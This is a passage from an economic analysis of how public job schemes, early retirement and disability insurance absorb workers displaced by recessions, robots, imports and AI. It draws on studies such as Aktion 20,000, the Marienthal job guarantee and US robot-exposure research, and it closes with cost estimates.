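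The calculation is easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose the north has 60 public employees per 1,000 residents and the south has 80, all earning €30,000. In the south, €24,000 buys what €30,000 buys in the north. The southern wage bill is then

80 × €30,000 = €2.4 million per 1,000 residents

If the south had northern staffing and the same real pay, the bill would be

60 × €24,000 = €1.44 million

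The difference of €960,000, or 40 percent of the actual bill, counts as subsidy. Of this, €600,000 pays for the 20 extra employees and €360,000 for the higher real wages of the other 60.

Alesina, Danninger and Rostagno concluded that about half of the public wage bill in southern Italy was a subsidy. Their method assumes that the north is a fair standard for comparison. It overstates the subsidy if the south needs more teachers because it has more children, and understates it if the north also employs people it does not need.

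They also found that public jobs discouraged private business in the south, partly by changing people's attitudes to education, job search and risk. A young person who can hope for a secure post with good real pay has less reason to take a private job or start a firm. A temporary, low-wage scheme would discourage private work much less. Permanent posts are also slow to reverse, since a clerk hired at 25 during a slump may stay on the payroll for forty years.

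### Lock-in and later employment

Most evaluations of temporary schemes measure whether participants later find regular jobs. They may not, partly because people on a scheme have less time and less need to look for other work. Economists call this effect lock-in.

Suppose an unemployed person has a 5 percent chance of finding a regular job each month, and the chance falls to 2 percent during a one-year scheme. After a year, 46 percent of people outside the scheme would have found a job, but only 22 percent of participants. The scheme would have to improve participants' later prospects considerably to make up the difference. In a deep slump, when the monthly chances might be 1 percent and 0.4 percent, the gap after a year would be only about 7 percentage points, so lock-in would do much less harm.

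By this reasoning, East Germany should have been a favourable place for job creation schemes. Bergemann and colleagues studied 2,235 people in the state of Saxony-Anhalt who became unemployed in the 1990s. They estimated the effect of entering a scheme on how quickly people found regular jobs, allowing for unobserved traits, such as motivation, that might affect both. Participants were much less likely to find a job during the first year. After that they were slightly more likely to, but the difference could be due to chance. Highly skilled women did benefit. The schemes had no clear effect on how long people kept the jobs they found.

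These results leave out the people most like the machinist. The sample excludes anyone over 50 at the start of 1990, and the main estimates exclude people who went straight from a closing plant into a scheme. Earlier East German studies disagree about whether the schemes helped. *The employment effects of job creation schemes in Germany* (Caliendo, Hujer and Thomsen, 2005), which covers a calmer period, found that the long-term unemployed were a notable exception in benefiting from participation.

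The best-known review of research on labour market programmes, by Card, Kluve and Weber (2018), covers more than 200 studies. It found that subsidised jobs in private firms tended to improve employment after a few years, while subsidised public jobs were relatively ineffective in both the short and long term. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2025) cites this finding but describes newer studies with more favourable results.

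A study of welfare recipients in Stockholm by Mörk, Ottosson and Vikman found that those who got temporary jobs in regular workplaces were more likely to be employed a few years later. Those the city placed in specially created outdoor jobs, such as picking up litter or clearing snow, tended to return to unemployment. This suggests a problem with the rule that subsidised work must be work nobody would otherwise do. The rule protects regular jobs from displacement, but it may also steer participants into tasks that no regular employer values.

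Ahammer and colleagues' study is the strongest evidence that a public job can lead to a regular one. In 2017 Austria began a programme called Aktion 20,000, which offered long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over a fully subsidised job for up to two years, mostly in public bodies and charities. A new government stopped taking applications after six months but honoured those already made. The programme was so short that people slightly too young for it never became eligible, so Ahammer and colleagues could compare them with people slightly older. They left out anyone within six months of the age limit.

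Participation raised the chance of having a regular, unsubsidised job by 43 percentage points four years after the programme began, at least two years after the subsidised jobs had ended. In the last two of those years, participants spent 256 more days in such jobs. About half of those who went on to regular work stayed with the employer that had taken them on under the programme. Fewer participants retired early, and there was little sign that the programme had taken jobs from anyone else.

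The programme's savings and extra revenue covered about 68 percent of its cost in four years, and it could eventually pay for itself if participants keep working until retirement. Staying in the subsidised job for more than about 16 months brought no further gain, so a shorter programme might have worked as well at lower cost. The comparison is most reliable for people close to 50, but the average participant was 54.6 and had fewer working years left.

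### When private employment is the wrong test

A programme cannot be blamed for failing to move people into regular jobs if there are none. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that the East German schemes had other aims, including giving people an income during mass layoffs and repairing the region's infrastructure, and that a full evaluation would count these. In Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), the economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner argue more generally that if a job programme is meant to improve people's lives, its results include dignity and social inclusion as well as later earnings.

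A public job looks poor as training beside a course that gets more people hired. But if it is meant as support, it should be compared with unemployment benefit or a disability pension, which do not usually lead to work either.

Judging a job programme only by how people feel while they are on it is harder to justify where regular jobs exist. Aktion 20,000 showed that many Austrians in their fifties who had been out of work for a year were employable, even though they might have seemed to have no realistic chance of a regular job. A government that looked only at how such people felt might keep them in subsidised jobs for longer than they needed.

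### The Marienthal job guarantee

Marienthal, a settlement in the Austrian municipality of Gramatneusiedl, was the site of a famous study of mass unemployment after its only factory closed in the Great Depression. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service of Lower Austria offered a job to every resident of the municipality who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner helped design the programme as an experiment and evaluated the results in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

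Participants first had about eight weeks of training and counselling. If they found work with a regular employer, a subsidy covered all of their labour costs for three months and two thirds for the next nine. The others could work for a new social enterprise, where they looked after children, renovated furniture, maintained public gardens, helped elderly residents and planned a cycle path. The enterprise adapted jobs to people who were ill or could only work part time. Pay was the minimum under collective agreements, around €1,500 a month in 2020, compared with an average wage of about €3,300 in the municipality.

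People had to attend the training, but they could refuse the job and keep their unemployment benefit. Nobody offered a job after the training refused it. Over the whole programme, 112 people qualified and 80 of them found a job: 45 in the social enterprise, 22 with a subsidised regular employer and 13 in regular work without a subsidy.

#### Three comparisons

Kasy and Lehner paired the 62 initially eligible people so that each pair had similar ages, education, health and work histories. They randomly chose one person in each pair to start in October 2020, while the other started in February 2021. That February, they compared people already in work with people who had just begun their training.

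This comparison is fair but brief, and the people still waiting may have felt better because they knew a job was coming. Kasy and Lehner therefore also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns without a job guarantee.

Finally, they tested whether the programme harmed other workers by comparing the whole municipality with a "synthetic" town, a weighted average of similar places. Before the programme began, they chose weights that made the average match Gramatneusiedl's unemployment over the previous ten years. If guaranteed jobs displaced regular ones, short-term unemployment should have risen in Gramatneusiedl relative to this average.

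#### Income and wellbeing

By February 2021, the first group had been employed for 53 percent of the days since the programme began, and the second group for 6 percent. Average monthly income was €1,280 in the first group and €888 in the second.

The first group also reported higher wellbeing, averaging 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 in the second group. They scored 0.68 rather than 0.57 on an index of what work provides, which covers money worries, activity, recognition, contact with others, a sense of shared purpose and a structure to the day. The clearest improvements were in money worries and recognition. Scores for structure, purpose and contact were also higher, but only about 20 people in each group answered these questions, so the differences could be due to chance. There was no clear effect on anxiety, depression or physical health.

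Participants might have exaggerated their wellbeing to please the researchers who had helped to create their jobs. Kasy and Lehner think this unlikely, because the programme did not affect answers about patience, trust and willingness to take risks, which a few months of work should not change. This is only a partial check, because someone who wanted to praise the programme would say they were happier rather than more patient.

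The gains lasted into February 2022, when participants scored 0.13 higher than unemployed people in the other towns on the index of what work provides, and also higher on social status. The income gain had shrunk to about €136 a month. These later comparisons are less reliable because only about 30 percent of the people approached in the other towns completed the survey, compared with about three quarters in Gramatneusiedl.

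#### Employment and displacement

Employment records give a firmer result because they are available for everybody. The table shows the average number of days people spent in each situation over three and a half years.

| | Gramatneusiedl | Other towns |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised job | 556 | 38 |
| Regular job without a subsidy | 198 | 169 |
| Self-employment | 17 | 8 |
| Registered as unemployed | 275 | 717 |
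| Outside the labour force | 201 | 314 |

Participants worked 555 more days than similar people elsewhere. About 93 percent of the extra days were in subsidised jobs, so the programme mainly provided work rather than returning people to the ordinary labour market. Participants also spent 113 fewer days outside the labour force, which suggests the job offer kept some of them from retiring or moving onto a disability benefit.

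Long-term unemployment in the area fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to less than 1 percent of the working-age population. None of the 25 comparison towns had as large a fall. Total unemployment fell by only about 1 point relative to the synthetic town, and roughly three in ten comparison towns did at least as well by the same measure. The difference between the two falls could be chance, or a few guaranteed jobs may have displaced regular ones.

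Complete displacement is unlikely. Kasy and Lehner calculate that it would have raised short-term unemployment from 3 to 4.5 percent, an increase their method should have detected. People also did not seem to stop looking for work in order to qualify. In the first nine months of unemployment, before the guarantee applied, residents of Gramatneusiedl found jobs faster than people in the comparison towns.

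#### Cost

Early accounts suggested that the programme would cost nothing extra. INET Oxford (2023) put the forecast cost at €29,841 per person a year, about the same as the €30,000 it gave for a year of unemployment benefits. Later records showed that benefits and employment programmes in the other towns cost much less than that, an average of €850 a month per person, or about €10,200 a year, partly because not everyone stayed unemployed throughout. In Gramatneusiedl the figure was €1,092 a month.

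In 2025 Kasy and Lehner wrote that higher incomes fully matched the additional cost. The version an economics journal accepted in February 2026, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, no longer supports that claim.

| Estimate | Extra cost per participant a month | Extra income per participant a month |
|---|---|---|
| Kasy and Lehner, to December 2022 | €388 | €390 |
| Kasy and Lehner, to March 2024 | €242 | Not given |
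| Economics for Inclusive Prosperity | €220 | €153 |
| Accepted journal version | €237 | €102 |

The employment service, AMS (2026), gives a different net cost of €102 per person a month, the same number that the journal version gives for the rise in income. In all of the 2026 estimates, the programme cost slightly more than unemployment.

By the journal's figures, participants received 43 cents in extra income for every additional euro the programme cost. Paying the additional €237 a month in cash would have given them the full amount. The guaranteed job is a better use of the money only if its other benefits to the participants and the town are worth at least €135 a month per person.

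## Whether robots and AI push workers into these programmes

Some people who lost work to recessions, bankruptcies and the decline of whole industries went onto disability benefits, took early pensions or moved into public jobs. Machines that replace workers might push people into the same programmes. They might also keep some people off disability benefits, since a robot that does the heavy lifting can prevent back injuries. Two American studies from 2026 differ on which effect is larger.

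*Robots and Non-Participation* (Di Giacomo and Lerch, 2026) estimates that each additional industrial robot in the United States between 1993 and 2014 displaced four workers from the labour force, and finds that those in heavily automated regions retired early or went onto disability insurance. By contrast, *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026) finds that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered yearly applications for Social Security Disability Insurance by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents.

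### How the studies measure robots

Both studies use a method that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed. Nobody counts the robots in each American town, so researchers estimate the number from the industries in the area and the robots those industries use nationally:

robot exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × new robots per 1,000 workers in that industry)

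Suppose car makers add 60 robots per 1,000 workers and no other industry adds any. In an area where car plants provide 10 percent of the jobs, exposure rises by 6 robots per 1,000 workers. Where they provide 1 percent, it rises by 0.6. (The real calculation leaves out robots that an industry would have bought simply because its output grew.)

American firms may buy robots for reasons that also affect disability claims, such as a shortage of healthy workers. European firms do not buy robots because of American workers' health, so both studies predict each area's exposure from robot adoption by European firms in the same industries and from the jobs the area had in 1970, before robots were common. If claims change more in areas with higher predicted exposure, robots are a likely cause.

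This reasoning fails if something else happened to the same industries at the same time. The risk is considerable, because 81 percent of new American robots between 2004 and 2016 went to car manufacturing. Altindag and colleagues have data on nineteen industries but calculate that their comparison effectively rests on about two, so in practice they are comparing places that make cars with places that do not.

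### Where displaced workers went

Lerch's doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Industrial Robots on U.S. Local Labor Markets* (2023), includes an earlier version of the study with Di Giacomo. It also found that each robot moved four people out of the labour force, and estimated what those people did or lived on instead.

| Activity or source of support | Share of those who left |
|---|---|
| Early retirement | 39.3% |
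| Income of a partner, parent or other household member | 25.1% |
| Savings | 14.3% |
| Disability benefits | 10.5% |
| College | 7.7% |
| None of these | 4.7% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent. The early retirement share has hardly changed since. *Automation and Disability* (Vu and Yin, 2026) quotes 39.1 percent from a 2024 version.

"Early retirement" here means claiming a Social Security pension before the full retirement age or drawing on a workplace pension. The United States had nothing like the European schemes for shrinking industries. A workplace pension is money that the worker and employer set aside, so only part of the 39 percent who retired early received any redistribution. Another 39 percent lived on their families or their savings. Public programmes therefore supported a minority of these people, or at most about half if everyone who retired early drew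 Social Security.

Young white people often went back to university, usually for a graduate or professional degree. The main route out of the labour force was disability insurance for white people aged 35 to 44 and early retirement for people near pension age. Men accounted for the whole fall in participation. Robots also hurt women's job prospects, but Lerch found no sign that women left the labour force as a result.

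Some of the people on disability benefits had become ill. In areas with more robots, jobless people of prime working age reported worse physical and mental health, and hospitals admitted more patients with severe mental disorders. Lerch attributes this to many Americans losing their health insurance with their job and then leaving illnesses untreated. The thesis does not rule out that others used the benefit as insurance against job loss. Its data come from separate surveys of different people, so they cannot show whether any one person was laid off, fell ill and then claimed benefits.

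Robots have also pushed people into early retirement in China. *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024) followed Chinese households over time and found that workers more exposed to robots were less likely to have a job and significantly more likely to retire early. These workers also took more technical training.

### Why disability applications fell

Altindag and colleagues used confidential Social Security records to compare applications in 557 local labour markets in 2004 and 2016. Applications fell most among people aged 55 to 64, by about 13 per 100,000 people of that age for each extra robot per 1,000 workers. Among women of that age, the fall was about 17 per 100,000.

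Robot exposure in the average area rose by 2.32 robots per 1,000 workers over the period, which implies about 19 fewer applications per 100,000 residents, or 35,000 fewer a year across all 557 areas. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered the application rate by only about 0.75 percent, so robots reduced applications in the average area by less than 2 percent.

Robots might have reduced applications by preventing injuries. Altindag and colleagues cite research that found fewer work injuries after firms adopted robots in the United States, Germany and Italy, and fewer workers' compensation claims in South Korea. In Norway, however, sick leave rose, often for back and joint problems among manual workers.

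The other possibility is that robots helped factories stay open. Each extra robot per 1,000 workers raised the share of 55- to 64-year-olds in work by about 0.28 percentage points, and applications fell most in this age group. An older worker with a bad back has less reason to apply if he or she still has a job. Similarly, Deshpande, Kellogg and colleagues find that better jobs for less-skilled men explain much of the national fall in applications since 2010.

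American car makers cut jobs during the recession of 2008 and 2009 and hired again afterwards, which could have reduced disability claims in car towns even without robots. Altindag and colleagues adjusted for changes in local car employment and, in a separate test, allowed for different trends in areas with different histories of car making. The estimate barely changed in either case. They also found fewer applications in places with a larger share of routine jobs. This measure does not depend on robot counts, but it shows only indirectly whether machines replaced those jobs.

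The recession may also have changed when people applied. If it led many people in car towns to claim in 2009 rather than in 2016, fewer people would have been left to apply in 2016. Adjusting for car employment would not fully solve this problem.

### Can both studies be right?

The results are opposite in direction but similar in size. In an area with 100,000 working-age residents, 70,000 of them in work, one more robot per 1,000 workers means 70 robots. Lerch's figures imply that these robots would move 280 people out of the labour force, about 29 of them onto disability benefits. Altindag and colleagues' figures imply 8 fewer applications a year. If 42 percent of those would have succeeded, a share Altindag and colleagues take from research on the Great Recession of the late 2000s, there would be about 3 fewer awards a year, or roughly 34 over ten years.

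Altindag and colleagues note that they counted applications from all residents, including refused ones, whereas Di Giacomo and Lerch studied people who had left work. Total applications can fall even as some displaced workers go onto benefits, if robots keep enough other people healthy or employed.

This is true but does not fully settle the matter, because Lerch's 10.5 percent is a share of the total increase in people outside the labour force. It therefore implies that the total number of people on disability benefits in these areas rose. That number could rise while applications fell if recipients stayed on benefits longer, but neither study measured length of stay.

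A difference in period explains more. Altindag and colleagues repeated their estimate with different end years, always starting in 2004.

| Last year compared with 2004 | Change in yearly applications per 100,000 residents for each extra robot per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|
| 2013 | +5.0 |
| 2014 | −2.3 |
| 2015 | −5.8 |
| 2016 | −8.2 |
| 2019 | −7.5 |

The figures for 2013 and 2014 are hard to distinguish from chance. Altindag and colleagues therefore found no clear effect on applications from 2004 to 2014, the years both studies cover. The increase in benefit receipt that Di Giacomo and Lerch found may come largely from the 1990s and early 2000s, and the fall in applications appears only after their data end.

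Altindag and colleagues found a similar pattern in employment. Robots reduced it early in the study period, had almost no effect around 2010 and increased it later. *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs* (Chung and Lee, 2023) found the same reversal between 2005 and 2016 and traced it mainly to the car industry.

Vu and Yin found that robots reduced employment between 1990 and 2019 about equally among people with and without disabilities, by 3.4 and 3.7 percentage points respectively. Employment fell most among the youngest and oldest workers. The losses among the oldest are closer to the earlier picture of displacement than to the gains for older workers that Altindag and colleagues report. But Vu and Yin combine three decades in one estimate, so early losses could outweigh later gains. They also use the same European robot data as the other studies, so an error in the shared method would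 affect all of them.

Robots seem to have pushed people into disability insurance and early retirement while they were reducing local employment, and to have stopped doing so when employment recovered. If so, AI's effect on these programmes will depend mainly on whether it leaves other jobs nearby for the people it displaces.

### The effect of Chinese imports

Competition from China gives a clearer example of displacement. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared American areas by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods between 1990 and 2007. To isolate the effect of this competition, it used the growth of Chinese imports in other rich countries, much as the robot research used data from abroad. Areas with more competition had higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labour force. Payments for unemployment, disability, retirement and healthcare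 also rose sharply there.

The United States had a programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Its payments grew far less than those of the general programmes. Disability insurance and Social Security pensions thus provided much of the support that Trade Adjustment Assistance was meant to give these workers.

*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that import competition stopped growing around 2010, but that the areas it hit still had lower employment and incomes in 2019. Retraining schemes or unemployment benefits that run out after some months poorly suit losses that last this long, whereas a disability benefit can last until retirement.

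A furniture plant that cannot match the price of Chinese imports closes, and its workers must compete for jobs with many others in the same town. A car plant that buys robots, by contrast, keeps making cars and may win business from its rivals. Altindag and colleagues cite studies of France and Spain in which firms that adopted robots grew at the expense of competitors, and Di Giacomo and Lerch report that European job losses occurred in firms that did not adopt robots.

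Studies that compare places can misjudge the effect of robots when the resulting job losses happen elsewhere. Suppose a plant in Michigan buys robots and takes business from a plant in Tennessee, which lays off 200 people. If 20 of them apply for disability benefits, applications rise in the area without robots, and comparing the two areas makes robots appear to reduce claims. Altindag and colleagues checked for effects on neighbouring areas and found that an area's own robots mattered most, but this check could miss effects on competitors farther away.

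AI could resemble either case. An accounting firm that uses AI might attract more clients and keep its staff, while smaller firms in other cities close. If AI reduces the need for accountants everywhere, the effect would be more like the China shock, but with job losses spread across office districts instead of factory towns.

### Older workers since ChatGPT

Sanzenbacher (2026), in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, looked for early signs of displacement among Americans aged 55 and over. The brief, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, uses the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. The survey interviews the same people a year apart, so it shows which workers had stopped working by the later interview.

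Sanzenbacher gave each worker's occupation a score from 0 to 100 for how well AI can do its tasks. Programmers score 97 and hospital orderlies 4. The score does not measure whether employers have replaced anybody. Its most important component relies on judgments by human experts and GPT-4, a 2023 AI model far weaker than today's.

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, an older worker whose occupation scored 18 points higher for AI exposure than another's was 0.55 percentage points less likely to stop working within a year, after adjusting for education, pay and other differences. Afterwards, this gap shrank by 0.50 percentage points and almost disappeared.

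The change is larger in the most exposed occupations. In Sanzenbacher's model, the share of older workers who stop working within a year rises from 8.7 to 11.1 percent for programmers and from 9.9 to 12.1 percent for accountants, but only from 13.5 to 13.7 percent for painters. Even at the higher rate, older programmers are less likely to stop working than older painters.

The increase in people becoming unemployed was statistically significant. The estimated increase in people leaving the labour force was just as large, at 0.28 points, but too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The estimate for people who called themselves retired was close to zero.

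The last follow-up interviews took place in the spring of 2026, and the data cannot yet show whether AI pushes older people out of the labour force. AI may not be responsible for the whole increase in unemployment. Sanzenbacher mentions that federal cuts to research spending could have affected the same occupations, and many technology firms were cutting staff after a pandemic hiring boom. On the other hand, the growth of AI start-ups may have created temporary jobs that hide some of the losses.

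### What leaving a job reveals about benefits

The brief contains no information on benefits. A 58-year-old who has stopped working might draw unemployment insurance, SSDI or a workplace pension, or live on a partner's salary. Someone who reports being retired in the survey may have no pension.

A year is also too short to see many workers move onto disability insurance. Altindag and colleagues cite a median of 7.6 months between the start of a disability and an application in the United States, and appeals take longer. In the Norwegian study of bankruptcies, the wait for a permanent pension averaged three years. Someone who lost a job to AI in 2025 and later goes onto disability benefits might not appear in the benefit records until 2027 or 2028.

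The robot studies allow a rough estimate of how many older programmers might move onto disability insurance. Sanzenbacher's estimates imply that among 1,000 programmers aged 55 and over, 24 more stop working each year than before. If they went onto disability insurance at the same rate as people who left the labour force because of robots, two or three of them would become recipients. The true number may be lower, because many of the 24 are still looking for work and programmers are less likely than factory workers to qualify.

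So far, the clearest sign of AI displacement among older workers is in the unemployment figures. Hidden support through other programmes would become important only if these unemployed workers later gave up looking for work and moved onto another benefit, or if AI started to push many more older workers straight out of the labour force.

### Desk workers and disability rules

American eligibility rules for disability insurance suit AI-exposed workers badly. Among older workers, 51 percent of those in jobs with above-average exposure have a degree, compared with 27 percent of those in jobs with below-average exposure. Average pay is $1,410 a week in the more exposed group and $869 in the less exposed group.

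About half of the exposed workers, including many clerks and secretaries, have no degree. They would struggle to qualify mainly because their old jobs were physically easy, not because of their schooling. Like the administrative clerk with a bad back, many would be refused before officials reached the vocational grid, because they could still do their old jobs.

Benefits also replace a smaller share of higher wages, though the difference is modest. Suppose the formula pays 90 percent of the first $1,300 of monthly earnings and 32 percent of earnings between $1,300 and $7,700. If past earnings match current pay, the average exposed worker on about $6,110 a month would get $2,709, or 44 percent, and the less exposed worker on about $3,766 would get $1,959, or 52 percent. A displaced office worker with no job prospects would still gain a good deal from a disability award, and screening is a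 much bigger barrier than the size of the benefit.

Mental illness is the most likely ground on which a programmer displaced by AI could qualify for disability insurance. Severe depression can stop a programmer from concentrating, and the claim can then no longer be refused because the applicant could still do the old job. Lerch found more hospital admissions for mental disorders in areas with many robots, so job losses from AI might well lead to more claims based on mental illness. But these conditions are hard to verify, and American judges have become stricter with such cases since 2008.

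The Dutch disability rules favour well-paid people because they compare what someone used to earn with what they could earn now. An accountant who earned €6,000 a month before falling ill and can now only do work that pays €3,500 has lost 42 percent. This is above the 35 percent threshold for a partial benefit. A shop assistant whose earning capacity falls from €2,600 to €2,300 because of illness has lost 12 percent and gets nothing. The loss must result from illness, so healthy accountants would not qualify even if AI had halved their pay.

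### Who would qualify at 25, 45 and 60

The table assumes that each person has lost work to AI, or to robots in the machinist's case, and lives somewhere with an early retirement scheme or public job programme.

| Person | US disability insurance | Early retirement | Public job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate of 25 who has never found a first job | No, for lack of a work record | No | Yes, after a spell of unemployment |
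| Accountant of 45 with back pain | Unlikely, since the old job was at a desk | No | Yes |
| Programmer of 60 with back pain | Unlikely, for the same reason | Yes, if the scheme covers the employer | Yes |
| Machinist of 60 with back pain | Likely, if he cannot do his old job or a similar one | Yes, if the scheme covers the employer | Yes |

#### At 25

A young graduate who has not found work was never laid off, so she is not strictly a displaced worker, although the job she trained for may have disappeared. A benefit office would not recognise her loss, because she has no earnings to replace and usually no insurance. *Robots and Non-participation in the US* (Lerch, 2020), an early draft of the robot research, found that young people who neither worked nor studied mostly lived with their parents and received no public money.

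Young people are likely to be among the first affected. Vu and Yin found that robots reduced employment among 16- to 24-year-olds more than among people in mid-career, which suggests that firms stop hiring before they dismiss experienced staff. Many young people responded to robots by studying for longer, but that may help less against a technology that does graduate work.

Of the three programmes, only a public job suits a young, educated worker. The Marienthal guarantee required nine months of unemployment but no minimum length of career. The companies that ran many East German schemes even preferred young, educated applicants.

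#### At 45

The accountant has paid into SSDI for twenty years, so he is insured, but he could claim benefits only if an illness ruled out desk work. He is also too young for the rules that help older applicants. Disability insurance was the main route for white people of about his age who left the labour force because of robots, but robots mostly displaced people without degrees, many of whom had done physical work.

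He is about 17 years from the earliest Social Security pension. European schemes seldom covered people under 50, and Aktion 20,000, Austria's subsidised-jobs programme, also started at 50. Unless a public job programme is open to all ages, he must rely on unemployment benefit, savings or a partner's income until he finds other work. People in their forties could therefore fall into the largest gap between these programmes, at an age when many have children and a mortgage.

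#### At 60

The programmer has more choices. In the United States she can claim a Social Security pension at 62, and Lerch notes that people without jobs can usually draw on workplace pensions in their fifties without most of the normal penalties. If she is ill, she has a reason to try disability insurance first, because it pays the full retirement amount at any age, while an early pension is permanently smaller. She would probably be refused, though, if she only had an ordinary bad back.

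A European early retirement scheme would best suit an older programmer displaced by AI, because eligibility would depend on her age and work record, not her health. But these schemes developed in large industrial firms with strong unions. Norway's private-sector scheme covered only firms that had joined through a collective agreement, so a programmer at a small software company could have been ineligible at an age when a machinist at a covered firm could retire.

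#### People who depend on desk jobs

AI could also increase disability claims among people who have never worked in an office. American officials often deny disability benefits to a machinist with a bad back because he could do lighter work, such as a simple clerical job. Desk jobs have long allowed people with physical limits to keep working, and the low physical demands of jobs exposed to AI probably help explain why careers in them used to last longer.

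If AI removes many of those jobs, people who can no longer lift or stand will have fewer alternatives. More of them may apply for disability insurance, but the official count of suitable occupations would not fall, because it comes from a 1966 publication. Unless the government updates the count, officials would keep refusing people on the grounds that they could do jobs that had largely disappeared.

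## What the programmes cost, and what they would cost under large-scale automation

The Netherlands spent 4.2 percent of its GDP on disability programmes in 1990 and 2.1 percent in 2007, according to Koning and Lindeboom. That put it just below Sweden (2.2 percent) and Norway (2.5 percent). The Dutch economy grew over that period, so inflation-adjusted spending fell by less than half.

The United States spends much less. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* puts the cost of SSDI in 2026 at 1.53 percent of taxable pay, or about 0.5 percent of GDP, excluding Medicare and the separate benefit for disabled people with low incomes. *U.S. Disability Benefits Modest by International Standards* (2016), from the think tank CBPP, found that US spending was low partly because eligibility rules were among the strictest in the rich world. The United States would spend about $1.3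 trillion a year if it spent the same share of GDP as the Netherlands did in 1990.

| Spending | Year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch disability programmes | 1990 | 4.2% |
| Dutch disability programmes | 2007 | 2.1% |
| US disability insurance, cash benefits and administration | 2026 | About 0.5% |
| Unemployment benefits, OECD average | 2019 | 0.7% |
| Active labour market programmes, OECD average | 2019 | 0.6% |
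| East German job-creation schemes | 1992 | 4.4% of East German GDP |

The averages for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, come from its *Social Expenditure (SOCX) Update 2023*. Active labour market programmes include training and help with job search as well as public jobs, so public jobs alone cost the average country less than 0.6 percent of GDP. Spending can rise quickly in an emergency. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, average spending on unemployment benefits doubled to 1.5 percent of GDP, and Austria's reached 3.2 percent.

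The table leaves out early retirement, because its cost is often split between several funds and employers.

### The net cost of one more recipient

Spending on a benefit is a poor measure of what it costs the government. Some recipients would have drawn another benefit without it, and others would have worked and paid tax. A better measure is

net annual cost = people admitted × (benefit + health cover + lost tax) − other benefits they would have drawn

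Lost tax revenue counts as a cost of a programme only for people who would otherwise have worked. If nobody would hire a machinist whose factory closed, the government loses the tax he used to pay whether or not he gets a disability award.

The average American on SSDI receives about $19,600 a year in benefits. Medicare adds roughly three quarters as much, or $14,700, based on the estimates Altindag and colleagues use. Suppose that 28 percent of recipients would otherwise have worked, as in the research on borderline applicants, and that each would have earned $25,000 and paid a fifth of it in tax. The lost tax is then $5,000 for each of these people, or $1,400 averaged over all recipients.

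The Dutch government re-examined many of its disability recipients in 1993 and stopped or reduced some of their benefits. About 30 percent of the money it saved went back out as unemployment benefit and social assistance. The same share of the American benefit would be about $6,000, so the net cost per recipient is

$19,600 + $14,700 + $1,400 − $6,000 = $29,700 a year

Other benefits could replace much more than 30 percent. The Norwegian workers who just missed an early pension replaced 69 percent of it with benefits from other programmes. At that rate, the net cost of the American recipient would be about $22,200. Some recipients would otherwise have had public health insurance for people on low incomes, which would reduce the net cost of Medicare.

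These are costs to the government. The country as a whole loses mainly the work that recipients would have done.

### One million more disability claims

Altindag and colleagues calculated what the government saved because robots reduced disability applications. They valued about 35,000 fewer applications a year at $3.4 billion, or roughly $97,000 each. This is a present value, meaning that it converts many years of future payments into a single sum today. It assumes that 41.8 percent of the applicants would have succeeded and that each award, starting at an average age of 53, would have cost $233,500 in cash benefits and Medicare:

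0.418 × $233,500 = about $97,600 per application

If AI led to more applications, the same figure would measure the added cost, which the table shows for one and three million extra applications.

| Extra applications | Awards | Cost at $97,600 each | Cost at 2026 benefit levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 418,000 | $98 billion | $163 billion |
| 3 million | 1.25 million | $293 billion | $490 billion |

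The last column is higher because it uses today's average cash benefit of $19,600 a year and raises Medicare costs in proportion. The estimate of $233,500 implies cash benefits of just under $12,000 a year. It comes from research on people who applied because of the Great Recession. Benefits have risen since then, and those applicants may also have had low earnings.

Both columns assume that the new applicants would succeed as often as those in the recession and stay on the benefit until 66. Neither column subtracts other benefits. Processing adds about $3,000 per application, whether or not it succeeds.

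The cost per application depends most on the success rate. Altindag and colleagues report that this rate averaged about 36 percent for applications made between 2005 and 2016, and had fallen to 31 percent by the end of that period. It would probably be even lower for displaced office workers, who often have to show that they cannot do a desk job. If only 20 percent succeeded, the cost per application would fall by about half. With success rates of 35 to 45 percent and starting ages of 50 to 55, Altindag and colleagues' estimates imply a cost of about $69,000 to $126,000 per application.

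These sums cover many years, so they can look alarming beside a yearly budget. At today's average benefit, the awards from one million applications would add about $8 billion a year in cash benefits, or 5 percent of what SSDI cost in 2025, plus $6 billion a year in Medicare spending. Three million applications would add about $25 billion in cash benefits, or 15 percent, plus $18 billion in Medicare spending.

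### Ten million displaced workers

The number of people who might need support is much less certain than the cost per person. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy specialists, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public about several possible futures. In the "rapid" one, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most mental tasks and robots surpass them at most physical ones.

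If AI progressed rapidly, the median economist expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. The superforecasters' median was 54.6 percent. If AI progressed slowly, the economists expected the share to fall to 59.2 percent, mainly because the population is ageing. The 4.2-point gap between the economists' two forecasts is about 11 million people, rounded down to 10 million in the survey. Economists expected unemployment to be only 6 percent even with rapid progress, so most people who lost work would no longer count as unemployed.

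The surveyed economists gave the rapid future a 14 percent chance on average. But the survey closed in February 2026, so their answers don't reflect AI progress since then.

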